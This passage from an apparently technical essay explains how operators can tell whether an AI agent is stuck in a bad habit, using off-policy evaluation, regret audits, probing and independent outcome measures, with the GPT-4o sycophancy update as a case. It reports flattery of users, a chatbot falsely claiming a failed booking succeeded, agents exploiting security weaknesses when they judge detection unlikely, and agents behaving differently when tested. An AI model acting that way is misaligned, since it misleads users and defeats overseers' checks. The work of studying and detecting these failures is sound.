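effective sample size  =  ( Σ_i w_i )² / Σ_i w_i²
```

If a hundred sequences each have a weight of 1 and one more has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about four. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) follows a recommendation to reject an estimate when the effective sample size is below 1% of the sample. The absolute number matters too, because 1% of a million conversations may be plenty, while 5% of two hundred is only ten.

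*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows how badly such estimates can fail in medicine. The researchers used records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors had decided every four hours how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give. The researchers grouped the doses into 25 combinations, trained a program on 80% of the patients to choose among them, and estimated its performance on the rest.

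Of the 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received exactly the treatments the program would have chosen. These patients were also unusual, staying an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment in a given state matched only 167 patients. Gottesman and colleagues report these counts as the effective sample sizes, and the formula above cannot give higher ones.

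One of the weighted estimates gave the highest value to a policy of never treating anyone. The only patients whose care matched that policy were those whom doctors had left untreated, and they were less ill to begin with. A doubly robust estimate favoured the trained program, but the program's apparent advantage disappeared in an estimate that used no model. The model overestimated values so much that it rated the program above a policy under which every patient survived an average stay. In a simpler check, patients died least often when their doctors' doses were close to the program's, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the program's recommendations with random doses or none.

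The program also recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of them aggressively and many had died, so the program's estimates suggested that a rarely tried treatment might work better. A live agent would soon test such an estimate by acting on it, but a fixed log can't supply new outcomes. Operators should therefore treat a logged result that favours a rare action as a reason to test that action. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating only policies close to existing practice and having doctors examine every stage. Researchers still use sepsis to test these methods, for instance in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025).

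### Why the agent departed from its habit

The untreated patients illustrate hidden confounding, in which something missing from the log influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose half of the assistant's users are calm and half are irritable, and the log doesn't record which. Calm users approve of honest answers 90% of the time and irritable ones 40%, so being honest with everyone would get 65% approval. The assistant is honest with 18% of calm users but only 2% of irritable ones, so its logged honest answers went mostly to calm users and have an approval rate of 85%. If both groups approve of flattery 70% of the time, the log makes honesty look 15 points better than flattery when it is really 5 points worse.

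More data of the same kind would not help, and as Gottesman and colleagues point out, no statistical test can verify that the log contains every confounder. A sensitivity analysis asks how strong the hidden influence would have to be to overturn the conclusion. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) limits that influence with a number Γ:

```
1/Γ   ≤   ( odds of the action, given everything that influenced it )
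          / ( odds of the action, given what the log records )         ≤   Γ
```

When Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, a logged correction may have to count up to 1.9 times to represent the users who would have reacted the same way, because the assistant corrects only 10% of users overall. The 15% who disapproved could then stand for 28.5% of all users, so honesty's approval rate could be as low as 71.5%, still above 70%. The conclusion fails once Γ passes about 2.1. In this example the true value is about 5.4, because the assistant so rarely corrected irritable users. Operators wouldn't know the true value, but they could ask whether a twofold influence is plausible.

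With several decisions in a row, the possible errors multiply, so a factor of 1.9 at each of ten steps compounds to about 600. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) concludes that estimates over several steps are almost always unreliable, even when the influence at each step is limited. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) study the case where the hidden factor stays the same or follows a stable pattern. They calculate the tightest bounds that the data and the sensitivity limit allow. More data make their estimates of these bounds more accurate but do not close the gap between the bounds. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) continues work on the problem.

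Unlike doctors, operators of an AI system can record everything the agent receives and the exact probability with which it chose each action. Recording both prevents hidden confounding, but it can return if the log omits the agent's memory or the earlier part of a conversation, or if staff intervene for reasons nobody records.

Operators may also find useful variation that nobody planned. For example, an earlier version of the assistant may have corrected users more often. *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers* (2019) discusses estimators that combine logs from several past policies. Suppose version A corrected a random 30% of users in 1,000 conversations, and version B corrected none in 9,000. If both versions served the same mix of users, operators can treat the combined log as if it came from one policy with a 3% propensity for correction, based on about 300 corrections. But if version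 A ran a year earlier, before users had got used to flattery, its results may no longer apply. Operators can check for this by comparing users' approval of flattery under the two versions. If approval differs, something besides the assistant's choice of action has probably changed.

An outage can serve the same purpose. For example, a failure might send requests for an hour to a backup model that corrects users more often. If the failure had nothing to do with who was using the service, those users resemble the ones just before and after. But they also got slower service and replies in a different style, and either could change approval. As with the lenient and strict recruiters in the hiring study, an outage can be used to measure an action's effect only if it affects the outcome through that action alone.

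### Auditing regret

In off-policy evaluation, an agent that never explores leaves the operators with no estimate. A regulator can instead make exploration a condition of approval. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose such an audit for pricing algorithms, which may settle on prices above the competitive level without any communication between sellers. Each algorithm has to show from its own logs that it could not have earned much more by pricing differently. The measure is calibrated regret:

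```
regret  =  max over σ of   (1/T) Σ_t  [ u_t( σ(p_t) ) − u_t( p_t ) ]
```

Here, p_t is the price in round t and u_t(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round, given demand and the other sellers' prices. σ is a rule that swaps each price for another, such as "charge 60 cents whenever you charged 66". The audit averages this quantity over the algorithm's logged price probabilities and estimates the profits at other prices using inverse propensity weighting.

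Comparing the algorithm with the best single price would be too lenient. In one example, a seller can recognise buyers who don't value either product highly. It charges them 0.30, and charges everyone else 0.66 to match its rival. No single price for all buyers would earn it more, so its regret against the best single price is zero or less. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and the calibrated measure detects this.

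To pass, the estimated regret plus a margin of error must be no more than twice a target. If every action has at least a fixed chance π_min of being taken in every round, the margin is

```
margin  =  k · p_max · ( 1/π_min + 1 ) · √[ 2 · ln( 2k²/α ) / T ]
```

where k is the number of prices, p_max is the highest price and α is the allowed error rate. An algorithm that explores too little has a large margin and fails even if its prices are perfectly competitive. Hartline and colleagues accept this because a seller can fix it cheaply by choosing a random price in a small share of rounds, and they prove that the cost in regret is no greater than that share.

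This puts the burden of proof in the right place for operators worried about a stuck agent, but the guarantee needs a great deal of data. For the assistant, the formula gives a margin of about 260 percentage points after 2,680 conversations, with two actions, a 5% chance of honesty, a maximum payoff of 1 and α at 5%. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 1.8 million conversations, or about 37,000 if the assistant is honest half the time. The formula requires so much data because it must hold even if demand shifts arbitrarily from round to round. The earlier figure of 134 honest answers assumed stable approval rates.

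*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes the requirement to try every price, since a seller may have good reasons to avoid some. It uses the highest regret compatible with the data. For example, suppose a seller with no costs charges 5 and sells to 60% of visitors, and has learned that 45% buy at 6. If demand never rises with price, 6.50 would earn at most 2.93 per visitor, less than the 3.00 the seller earns now, so the seller needn't try it. An untried price of 4 might sell to everyone and earn 4.00, so the seller could still fail the test. The assistant that only flatters would also fail, because honesty might win 100% approval, so the assistant's regret could be as high as 30 points.

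Both audits depend on the goal the agent is judged against. The regulator doesn't know a seller's true costs, so it passes the seller if any cost within a set range would make its prices look reasonable. In simulations by Hartline, Wang and Zhang, some algorithms that had settled on prices above the competitive level failed when the range was narrow but passed when it was much wider. An operator should therefore choose the outcome to measure before the audit, so that the agent can't pass by being judged against whichever goal suits its behaviour. The calculation also takes the other sellers' prices in each round as given. For the assistant, that means taking users' present expectations as given, even if months of flattery produced them.

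### Logs of language models

A language model's action is a whole text, so the old policy will almost never have written exactly what the new one would write. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) measured how this affects estimates from logged data, using five policies and 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They treated GPT-5's ratings as the truth and checked how often each method ranked two policies in the right order. The self-normalised estimator was right 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% to over 80%, but the resulting inverse-propensity estimates were still right only 47% of the time.

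A large effective sample size shows only that a few logged answers don't dominate the estimate. The log may still contain hardly any answers typical of the new policy. Landesberg and Narayan derive a limit on precision that makes this clear:

```
standard error  ≥  σ · α / √( β · n )
```

α is the share of the new policy's answers that fall in some region, β is the share of the old policy's answers that fall there, and σ is the smallest spread of outcomes in that region. If 90% of the new policy's answers are of a kind that makes up 1% of the log, the standard error is at least 9σ/√n. The log then has to be at least 81 times as large as a direct sample of the new policy's answers with the same spread. The propensities themselves were unreliable as well. Even for a copy of the logged model, which should have had an effective sample size of 100%, the figure was 26% before stabilisation.

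Landesberg and Narayan had each policy write new answers, then scored them with a language model calibrated against some of GPT-5's ratings. This put the policies in the right order 94% of the time, but they were testing their own software, and users may not agree with GPT-5. New answers also provide no direct evidence of how users would have reacted to them. Landesberg and Narayan think logged data may still be enough for short answers, small changes to a model, or a choice among a few tools. Operators of the flattering assistant can bring their problem closer to these easier cases by sorting answers into agreement and correction, if the answers within each type are similar enough.

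Other researchers weight answers by how similar they are. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) does this for sentences when choosing prompts from logged user feedback. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) evaluate a new model from a small number of human ratings of an older one. They match the two models' answers by meaning and use the ratings to correct automatic scores, without needing either model's probabilities. Their method beat the alternatives they tried on synthetic and real tasks. However, matching by meaning assumes that similar answers deserve similar ratings, and this assumption is weakest for the comparison the assistant most needs, between flattering and honest answers. A measure that put "Your plan is sound" close to "Your plan is unsound" would credit the honest answer with the approval users gave the flattering one.

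Language models can also fill gaps in a log with guesses. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) uses them to estimate what would have happened to patients under treatments they didn't receive, and reports that this helps with poor coverage in medical data. The guesses add outside knowledge that a stuck agent's log lacks. But they are still predictions, and a model with the same mistaken idea of how people take criticism would repeat the agent's error.

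For agents that take many steps, a log can become misleading as soon as a new policy departs from it. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested the common practice of replaying a logged task and substituting another model's recorded output partway through. She restored coding agents to a saved point, let either the same model or a different one continue, and compared the results. After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the logged one in about three-quarters of cases, and only 3% to 8% of the logged states that followed were still valid. Predictions from the logs were wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the actual run was a success. This evidence about success is much weaker than the evidence that the states diverge, because it rests on only five cases and the two small models solved at most 3% of tasks. One of those models also often departed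 from its own log even without a switch.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes learning a simulator of the environment from logs and running the new policy in it, which avoids the product of weights. A simulator trained on conversations full of flattery would still have to extrapolate users' reactions to a correction. Restoring a saved state, as Gonuguntla did, produces real responses from a software environment, but operators can't return a user to the moment before the assistant agreed with them.

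## What can be learned by questioning the agent and forcing it off its usual path?

Counterfactual probing means asking an agent what it expects from actions it doesn't take, or changing its inputs, evidence or actions and watching how it responds. Operators can copy the agent and put the copy in almost any situation, though they can't return a user to an earlier moment. Some probes need no users. Probing is most useful for finding out why an agent behaves as it does, but operators still need real outcomes to judge whether the behaviour is best.

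### Asking for predictions

In the simplest probe, operators ask a copy of the agent to predict the results of actions it rarely takes. For each of several situations, they ask how likely the user is to approve if the agent agrees with the user, and how likely if it corrects the user. They record the answers before collecting any outcomes, then compare them with users' responses in a randomised holdout. A pricing program already calculates such predictions, so its operators can read them directly.

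If the flattering assistant reports its belief accurately, it predicts 70% approval for flattery and 30% for honesty. When honesty really gets 80%, ten honest answers are usually enough to expose the error, while showing that honesty beats flattery takes 134. But a failed prediction doesn't prove that the agent is stuck. If honesty really gets 60%, the prediction of 30% is badly wrong, yet flattery still wins more approval. The assistant that settled on honesty would also fail the test, because it expects 20% approval for flattery when the true figure is 70%. A failed prediction is therefore a reason to run the larger test of whether the alternative is better.

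Hypothetical questions can expose a misspecified model without observing any outcomes. Operators can tell one copy of the agent to suppose that users approve of flattery 90% of the time, tell another to suppose 50%, and ask both how often users approve of honesty. Answers of 10% and 50% would suggest that the agent treats flattery and honesty as opposites, while similar answers would suggest that it estimates them separately. Xu and colleagues assume that language models treat them as opposites, and these questions would be a quick first check of that assumption.

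This probe can mislead because an agent's stated beliefs may not drive its actions. An assistant may say that people welcome honesty because it has read that they do, and flatter them anyway. Operators can compare its words with its choices by announcing a bonus for honest answers. An agent that maximises approval, and expects people to approve of 70% of flattering answers and 30% of honest ones, should become honest once the bonus is worth more than 0.4 approvals per answer. If it claims to expect 65% approval for honesty but doesn't switch until the bonus reaches 0.4, its choices fit a belief of 30% better than the 65% it claims. The result is ambiguous if the agent treats the announcement as an instruction to be honest.

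### Rules that agents write for themselves

Many language-model agents keep written notes, which may record the actions the agent has given up on. Researchers first studied this kind of giving up through behaviour alone. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) counted "suffix failures", runs in which a model never picks the best option again after some early round. In most of the set-ups it tested, the model hardly ever chose the best option in many runs and almost always chose it in a few. Suffix failures were much more common than with two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and a rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty. The runs lasted 100 rounds, too few for total reward to reflect the full loss, and longer runs would not have fixed the problem. Those models are now old, but in 2025 *When Greedy Wins* found the same failure in models trained specifically on such problems.

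Much newer models can also stop testing too soon. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules. The agents played each game several times and could carry lessons forward, but their weights did not change. In one game, GemForge, players combine ingredients to make increasingly valuable gems. After one failed combination, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote "never combine tier-3 gems". It then treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, when the best possible score was 791.

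In another run with the same model, the surrounding software condensed the agent's experience into a prompt for its next attempt. The only advanced combination the agent had tried, jade with opal, had failed. The new prompt included a rule never to combine gems from the second or third tier, which ruled out a combination that would have worked. An agent that obeys a rule like this will never see the result that would refute it.

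Operators can search such notes for every rule that forbids an action, check how many trials each rule is based on, and have a copy of the agent try the action. Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the interactions behind it, which would make these checks much easier. But correct notes don't guarantee sensible behaviour. In a game about assigning guests to hotel rooms, another Opus 5 run correctly recorded which guests could not be neighbours, then filled the rooms so carelessly that no safe room was left for a later guest.

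These runs are illustrations, and the study does not estimate how common they are. Its statistical evidence for narrow exploration is weaker. On games that stayed the same between attempts, the researchers compared the three best human players with Opus 5 agents using six different memory methods. The humans repeated less of their previous action sequence (average similarity 0.54, against 0.66 for the agents). After a drop in score, they set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, against 22% for the agents, but the human figure rests on only 39 drops, so this gap could be chance. The three players were the best of between 21 and 30 participants, and the average participant had a lower peak score than all but one of the agent set-ups.

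Among the memory methods the study compared, Kimi K3 did best when it kept complete records, but Opus 5 scored highest with the method that had produced the bad rule about gems, so blaming condensed notes would be too simple.

### Changing one feature of the input

An assistant may agree with users because they are right or because they have stated an opinion. To tell which, operators can write pairs of messages that differ only in the opinion stated. For example, one message says that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, and the other says it isn't. Operators send each message several times to fresh copies of the assistant, since a language model's answers vary, and count how often the assistant's verdict follows the user's.

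This comparison can reveal flattery that is hard to see in a log. If 90% of users' claims are true, an honest assistant agrees with 90% of them and a complete flatterer agrees with all of them. In the paired test, the honest assistant never changes its verdict, while the flatterer changes its verdict every time.

Operators should use questions with known answers and vary only the user's stated opinion. If one user also claims to be a pharmacist, that user's opinion is evidence, and the assistant may be right to give it some weight. Even a clean result shows only that the answer depends on the user's opinion, not why. The agent may flatter because it underrates honesty or because flattery really does win more approval.

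Operators can also change details that should make no difference. Li and colleagues did this in ten of their games by changing characters, menus or layouts between attempts while keeping the hidden rules. On a scale where 100 is roughly the best known score, Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the same game repeated, but by only 2.2 when the details changed. Opus 5 slowed much less, from 4.1 to 3.5. GPT-5 Mini went wrong in one run where it had to choose dishes for a king with fixed tastes. In three of its first five attempts, it served the first dish on every menu, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position.

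An operator can shuffle the order of an agent's options. If the agent keeps picking the same position whichever option is there, its habit has little to do with what its actions achieve. But even if it picks the same option after every shuffle, that choice may still be based on a wrong belief about the alternatives.

### Supplying contrary evidence

Operators can also give a copy records that contradict its belief and see whether its predictions and actions change. They should measure both, because a belief can change substantially before behaviour does. Suppose the one-parameter assistant has 100 flattering conversations in its record, and operators add honest ones with 80% approval. After 60 of these, its predicted approval for honesty has risen from 30% to about 49%, but it still flatters every time. After 70, it switches to honesty. An assistant that keeps separate estimates and gave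 up honesty after three approvals in five tries would switch within ten honest conversations, because eight approvals in those ten would raise its estimate for honesty from 60% to 73%, above the 70% for flattery. The amount of evidence an agent needs therefore helps operators infer what kind of model it has.

If operators tell a flattering assistant that users welcome corrections, it may simply agree with them and learn nothing. Operators can check for this by giving one copy evidence in favour of honesty and another copy equally strong evidence in favour of flattery, then watching how both answer new questions. If each copy repeats what it was told but behaves as before, it was flattering the operators and had not changed its beliefs.

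Contrary evidence can also fail to correct an agent because its memory is full of its own mistakes. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models ten records about an invented company, nine of which contained a figure with one wrong digit. At each step, the model read eight records drawn at random, answered a question about the figure and added its answer to the store. Nothing was ever deleted. After 150 steps, 39 of 220 runs with five models had mostly true records and 173 had mostly false ones. The other 3.6% ended in the range between, compared with the 20.6% expected if outcomes were evenly spread.

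The researchers explain this with a copy function, the probability that a model repeats the falsehood given the share of false records it has just read. The average effect of one more answer is

```
expected change in false share  =  ( γ − f ) / n
```

where f is the false share of the store, γ is the probability that the next answer is false, and n is the number of records once that answer is in the store. Suppose half of 20 records are false and the model answers falsely 80% of the time. The false share then rises by 0.3/21, or about 1.4 percentage points on average. This gives only the average direction of the next step. With nine of the ten starting records false, four of the five models tended to drift towards the truth, but this didn't save them from ending up with mostly false stores.

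Chen and colleagues then replaced each model with a simulation that used only its measured copy function. In the larger set of runs, the simulations correctly ranked the five models by how often their stores ended up mostly false. A simulated reader that answered falsely 30% of the time, regardless of what it read, ended in the middle range in 113 of 300 runs. This is good evidence that the split comes from models copying a falsehood more often as they read more copies of it.

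A single run can mislead an operator, because the same starting memory can lead to either outcome. It is better to run many copies and look at the whole spread of results. True records also help more when they are added early. One true record added to the original ten lowers the false share from 90% to about 82%, but one added to 160 records, of which 159 are false, lowers it by only 0.6 points. In a first set of 15 runs per condition, 47% of stores ended up mostly false without verified entries. Adding verified entries at the start cut this to 20%, while adding the same number at the end cut it only to 40%. The three conditions ranked in the same order in 220 runs per condition.

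If an agent ignores a correction late in its deployment, operators can give the same evidence to a copy with an empty memory. If the copy answers correctly, the original's accumulated notes are probably at fault. Operators should also question the original more than once, because one wrong answer doesn't prove that it can no longer produce the right one. Among agents with contaminated memories, the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts was 38 percentage points higher than the chance on a single attempt. New memory entries also need to be checked against the world, not just for consistency with existing entries. A filter that checked for consistency left every model's memory about 99% false, because it favoured entries that agreed with the false majority.

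These numbers come from an artificial setting with random retrieval. When Chen and colleagues retrieved records by similarity of meaning, the share of mostly false stores changed by 50 percentage points in one condition. Their mathematical limits also don't apply to memories that overwrite old entries. But the problem extends beyond small models and invented facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in 2025, ended with mostly false records in all 20 runs. In tests with real facts, models that read only false records repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

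### Whether responsiveness is the right thing to test

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that safety tests should measure an agent's "teachability", meaning its ability to absorb corrections. They are mainly concerned with agents that can alter the way they learn. Such an agent might behave well today while losing the ability to correct problems that its operators discover later. To measure teachability, they propose giving the agent a fixed batch of corrections and seeing how much its behaviour or internal state changes, or testing whether it can unlearn a behaviour within a set number of examples.

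Wang and colleagues' experimental evidence is slight. They trained a small classifier either up to a fixed budget or well beyond it. Accuracy was about 92% in both cases, but the improvement from a fixed correction fell from 0.50 to 0.44 percentage points with the longer training. That drop is much smaller than the reported variation around each figure, which was more than 0.3 points. They present the study as an illustration of their argument and don't claim it shows what happens in deployed systems.

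The argument is still right about repair, since more evidence won't help an agent that doesn't respond to it, but it is less useful for detecting that an agent is stuck. The assistant that gave up honesty after a few unlucky trials would pass a test of responsiveness, because it would learn quickly from new trials. It flatters because it never gets those trials in normal use. If the feedback is biased, a responsive agent may learn to flatter faster.

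For dangerous actions, Xu and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, which is to design agents that cannot form the beliefs that would justify misbehaviour, whatever they observe. Their pessimistic agents stayed honest at every level of risk because experience didn't change their beliefs. The two positions are easier to reconcile if a test distinguishes between sources of evidence. Operators may want an agent to respond readily to their corrections without becoming more willing to break a rule each time it does so unpunished.

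### Forcing a different action and then letting go

The most direct probe is to make the agent take a different action for a while, let it learn from the results, and then remove the override. A return to the old habit does not prove that the agent was right, and the running example shows why.

Suppose four assistants have each given 1,000 flattering answers, with 70% approval. Two use the one-parameter model, and two keep separate estimates but currently rate honesty lower. Operators force each assistant to give 500 honest answers, then repeat the test on fresh copies with 2,500 honest answers.

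| Agent's model | True approval of honesty | After 500 honest answers | After 2,500 honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 80% | Returns to flattery | Stays honest |
| One parameter | 60% | Returns to flattery | Stays honest |
| Separate estimates | 80% | Stays honest | Stays honest |
| Separate estimates | 60% | Returns to flattery | Returns to flattery |

The first two assistants behave identically after release, although honesty is better for one and worse for the other. The one-parameter assistant's tipping point is a record with 60% flattery when honesty gets 80% approval, and one-third flattery when honesty gets 60%. After 500 honest answers, two-thirds of the record is still flattery, so both assistants return to it. After 2,500, flattery makes up only about 29%, so both stay honest, even the one that would win more approval by flattering. Returning to flattery shows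 that the old habit can survive this much contrary experience, and staying honest shows that the new habit can sustain itself, but neither result shows which habit is better.

The outcomes during the forced period do show it. Approval of honesty will be close to either 80% or 60%, and with 500 answers the standard error is only about two percentage points. Operators should compare these results with those of randomly chosen users who kept the usual assistant over the same weeks, and give users enough time to adapt. If honesty did better but the agent went back to flattery after release, more experience of the same kind may not be enough to repair it.

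Forcing an agent off its usual path can also reveal how other agents react, which may not be visible in normal operation. Suppose two shops use pricing programs, and each shop earns 100 a day at a high price. Operators force one program to cut its price for a day, and its shop earns 130. The other program responds with low prices for five days, during which each shop earns 70, and then both return to the high price. The cut looks profitable after one day, but over all six days the shop earns 480 instead of 600. Returning to the high price was therefore sensible for the shop, but the test has exposed a threat that keeps prices high for customers. A log of steady prices would never show that threat.

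van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, measured how much a smooth record can conceal. They study groups that decide by consensus, such as the states that govern Antarctica. In their simulations, two learning agents took turns making either a modest or a demanding proposal, and the other could support it, stand aside or veto it. Some vetoes led to a period of punishment. The researchers trained 1,000 pairs for two million rounds and then checked the rules each pair had learned. A path check asked whether either agent could gain by changing an action in the situations those rules would normally produce. A full audit asked the same about every situation, including punishment and proposals that neither agent usually made.

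In one setting where the game was very likely to continue from round to round, the pairs agreed in 95.1% of the final rounds. Of these pairs, 88.9% passed the path check, but only 0.3% passed the full audit. Punishment made up just 0.1% of the final rounds, so the agents had little recent experience of it, although the comparison doesn't prove that this caused the failures. When the agents started with higher estimates of what their actions would earn, they agreed in only 76.6% of rounds, but 38% to 39% of pairs passed the full audit, so more agreement did not indicate sounder rules.

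The researchers also restarted each trained pair in the middle of a dispute, without forcing any particular action. After 2,000 more rounds, 28.1% of the agents had changed their rules for punishment, compared with fewer than 0.1% of those restarted in ordinary play. Yet in 83.5% of rounds, both groups reached an agreement in which one agent stood aside. An operator who checked only whether the usual behaviour had returned would have missed the change.

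These are simple simulated learners. Van Elteren and Kleshnina stress that failing the audit means an agent could gain by departing from its rule, not that agreement is about to collapse. They could run the full audit only because they knew the payoff of every action in every situation. An assistant's operators don't know these payoffs, so they would have to create the rare situations and measure what happens.

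### How a probe can teach misbehaviour

Forcing an agent to try an action also teaches the agent. In the deception model of Xu and colleagues, an agent may behave well solely because it overestimates the risk of being caught. Exploiting a security weakness is better for the agent than reporting it only if that risk is below 45%. Suppose an agent estimates the risk at 55%, as confidently as if it had seen 11 of 20 attempts fail. It will report the weakness.

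If the real risk is only 20%, a probe can end this good behaviour. If operators force ten exploits and two fail, the agent now counts 13 failures in 30 attempts, a risk of about 43%, and exploiting looks slightly better than reporting. Once released, it tries again, finds that it usually succeeds, and becomes more confident. Xu and colleagues show that when the real risk is below the threshold, exploiting becomes a stable state for an agent that can believe in either a high or a low risk. An agent that cannot believe in a low risk would go back to reporting.

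An agent can learn the same lesson in a harmless test environment, even if real exploits are dangerous. If the test never catches the agent, five forced successes lower its estimated failure rate to 11 in 25 attempts, or 44%. It may then try an exploit in the real system, where the failure rate is 60%. Failures there would correct its estimate, but only after real attempts. Forcing an honest assistant to flatter can likewise teach it that flattery wins more approval.

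Operators should therefore run forced trials on a copy that never goes back into service. They should keep the copy's transcripts, scores and notes out of the main agent's training data, memory and context. If a trial has to involve real users, the main agent should not learn from their responses either. If the trial shows that the alternative is better by the operators' own standard, they can decide separately what to teach the main agent.

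Simulated users make it easier to isolate a probe, but a language model playing the user may respond to correction the way the agent wrongly expects people to, which would make the agent's prediction look correct. Before relying on simulated users, operators should check them against real responses to the same alternative action. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour under probing is weaker evidence than good behaviour in ordinary use.

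## How can operators find out that the feedback rewards the wrong behaviour?

Even an assistant with accurate beliefs will flatter users if its feedback is biased. Suppose users now approve of 70% of flattering answers and 60% of honest ones, but honest answers solve the user's problem 90% of the time and flattering ones only 30%.

A 5% holdout scored by approval would support the agent's habit of flattering users. The random assignment is sound, and the agent correctly expects 60% approval for honest answers and 70% for flattery. About 197 honest answers are enough to detect that ten-point gap. More conversations would only make the operators more confident in the wrong conclusion that flattery is better. Any off-policy estimate that uses approval as its outcome would do the same.

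Suppose someone checks whether the problem was solved in 20 randomly chosen conversations of each kind. On average, they will find 18 successes among the honest answers and 6 among the flattering ones. The standard error of this 60-point gap is about 12 points, so 40 conversations are enough to detect it, and even an expensive check can be affordable. The operators still need the random assignment, because otherwise there would be no honest answers to check.

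### What makes a measure independent

An independent measure should come from people other than those who give the feedback. A user who has just been told that their business plan is sound may well report that the assistant solved the problem. A reviewer who doesn't know which answer the user hoped for has less reason to agree.

Operators should also use a different kind of measurement from the original feedback. Replacing the thumbs-up with a five-star rating achieves little, because both record how pleased the user is. Running a repaired program through tests that someone wrote beforehand gives a different kind of evidence. Checking again later also helps, since the owner of the business plan will know much more about it in six months.

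Finally, the agent must have no way to influence the result of the check. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated booking service in which the chatbot's booking tool fails but the user can't see the error. The chatbot earns approval by falsely claiming that the booking succeeded. An operator would catch this by checking the airline's records, but not by relying on the chatbot's own summary of the conversation. Operators should also wait until the agent has answered before choosing which conversations to check. They should keep the results out of its training, because once a measure becomes part of the reward, training favours anything that raises it, including ways of gaming it.

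An independent measure can make mistakes, provided it makes them equally often for every action. If reviewers accept 90% of the answers that solved the problem and 20% of those that didn't, then

```
measured gap  =  ( 0.90 − 0.20 ) × true gap  =  0.70 × 60  =  42 points
```

The gap shrinks, but honest answers still score higher. But if the same reviewers find flattering answers convincing and accept 80% of the ones that failed, they give flattery a success rate of 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 80% = 83%, the same as honest answers.

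### Four places to get the truth

Operators can get independent measurements in several ways, and none is cheap, quick and accurate at once.

| Measure | Cost per case | Delay | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review of the conversation | High | Hours or days | Convincing but wrong answers; no view of what happened next |
| Delayed outcome, such as whether the same problem returns | Low once the system records it | Weeks or months | Other causes of the outcome; users who leave |
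| Random audit that investigates the whole case | Highest | Weeks to a year or more | Few cases, so a large sampling error |
| Follow-up survey | Low | Days | Users who don't reply or don't know that the answer failed |

Surveys are cheap, but non-response can badly distort their results. If half the users with a solved problem reply and only a tenth of the others do, 68% of replies about flattery will report success, although the true rate is 30%. For honesty, the figure will be 98% instead of 90%. Honesty still scores higher than flattery, but the measured gap is 30 percentage points instead of 60.

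Delayed outcomes avoid this problem when the system records them automatically, though a long delay is a reason to assign whole users rather than single answers. A separate problem is that the agent may have partly caused these outcomes, even when they are measured correctly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began to withdraw it on 28 April because it had made the model markedly more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), tests on fixed sets of questions had generally looked good before the launch, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly report flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's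 launch process did not include a test for flattery. The company relied on the users' reactions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. It later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In some cases, the assistant's memory of a user also made the flattery worse.

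OpenAI then added tests for flattery and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The last change should help with users who later realise that the assistant flattered them, but it will not help with those who never find out, because they remain satisfied.

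OpenAI described its account of the causes as an early assessment and published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed. But a live test scored by users' reactions did favour the worse model, while a few people who judged it another way had doubts. The company noticed the problem within days of the full launch, but might have taken much longer to spot a more gradual change.

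### Do people really prefer answers that leave them worse off?

The running example assumes that users prefer the less useful answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this assumption for advice about personal conflicts. They first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

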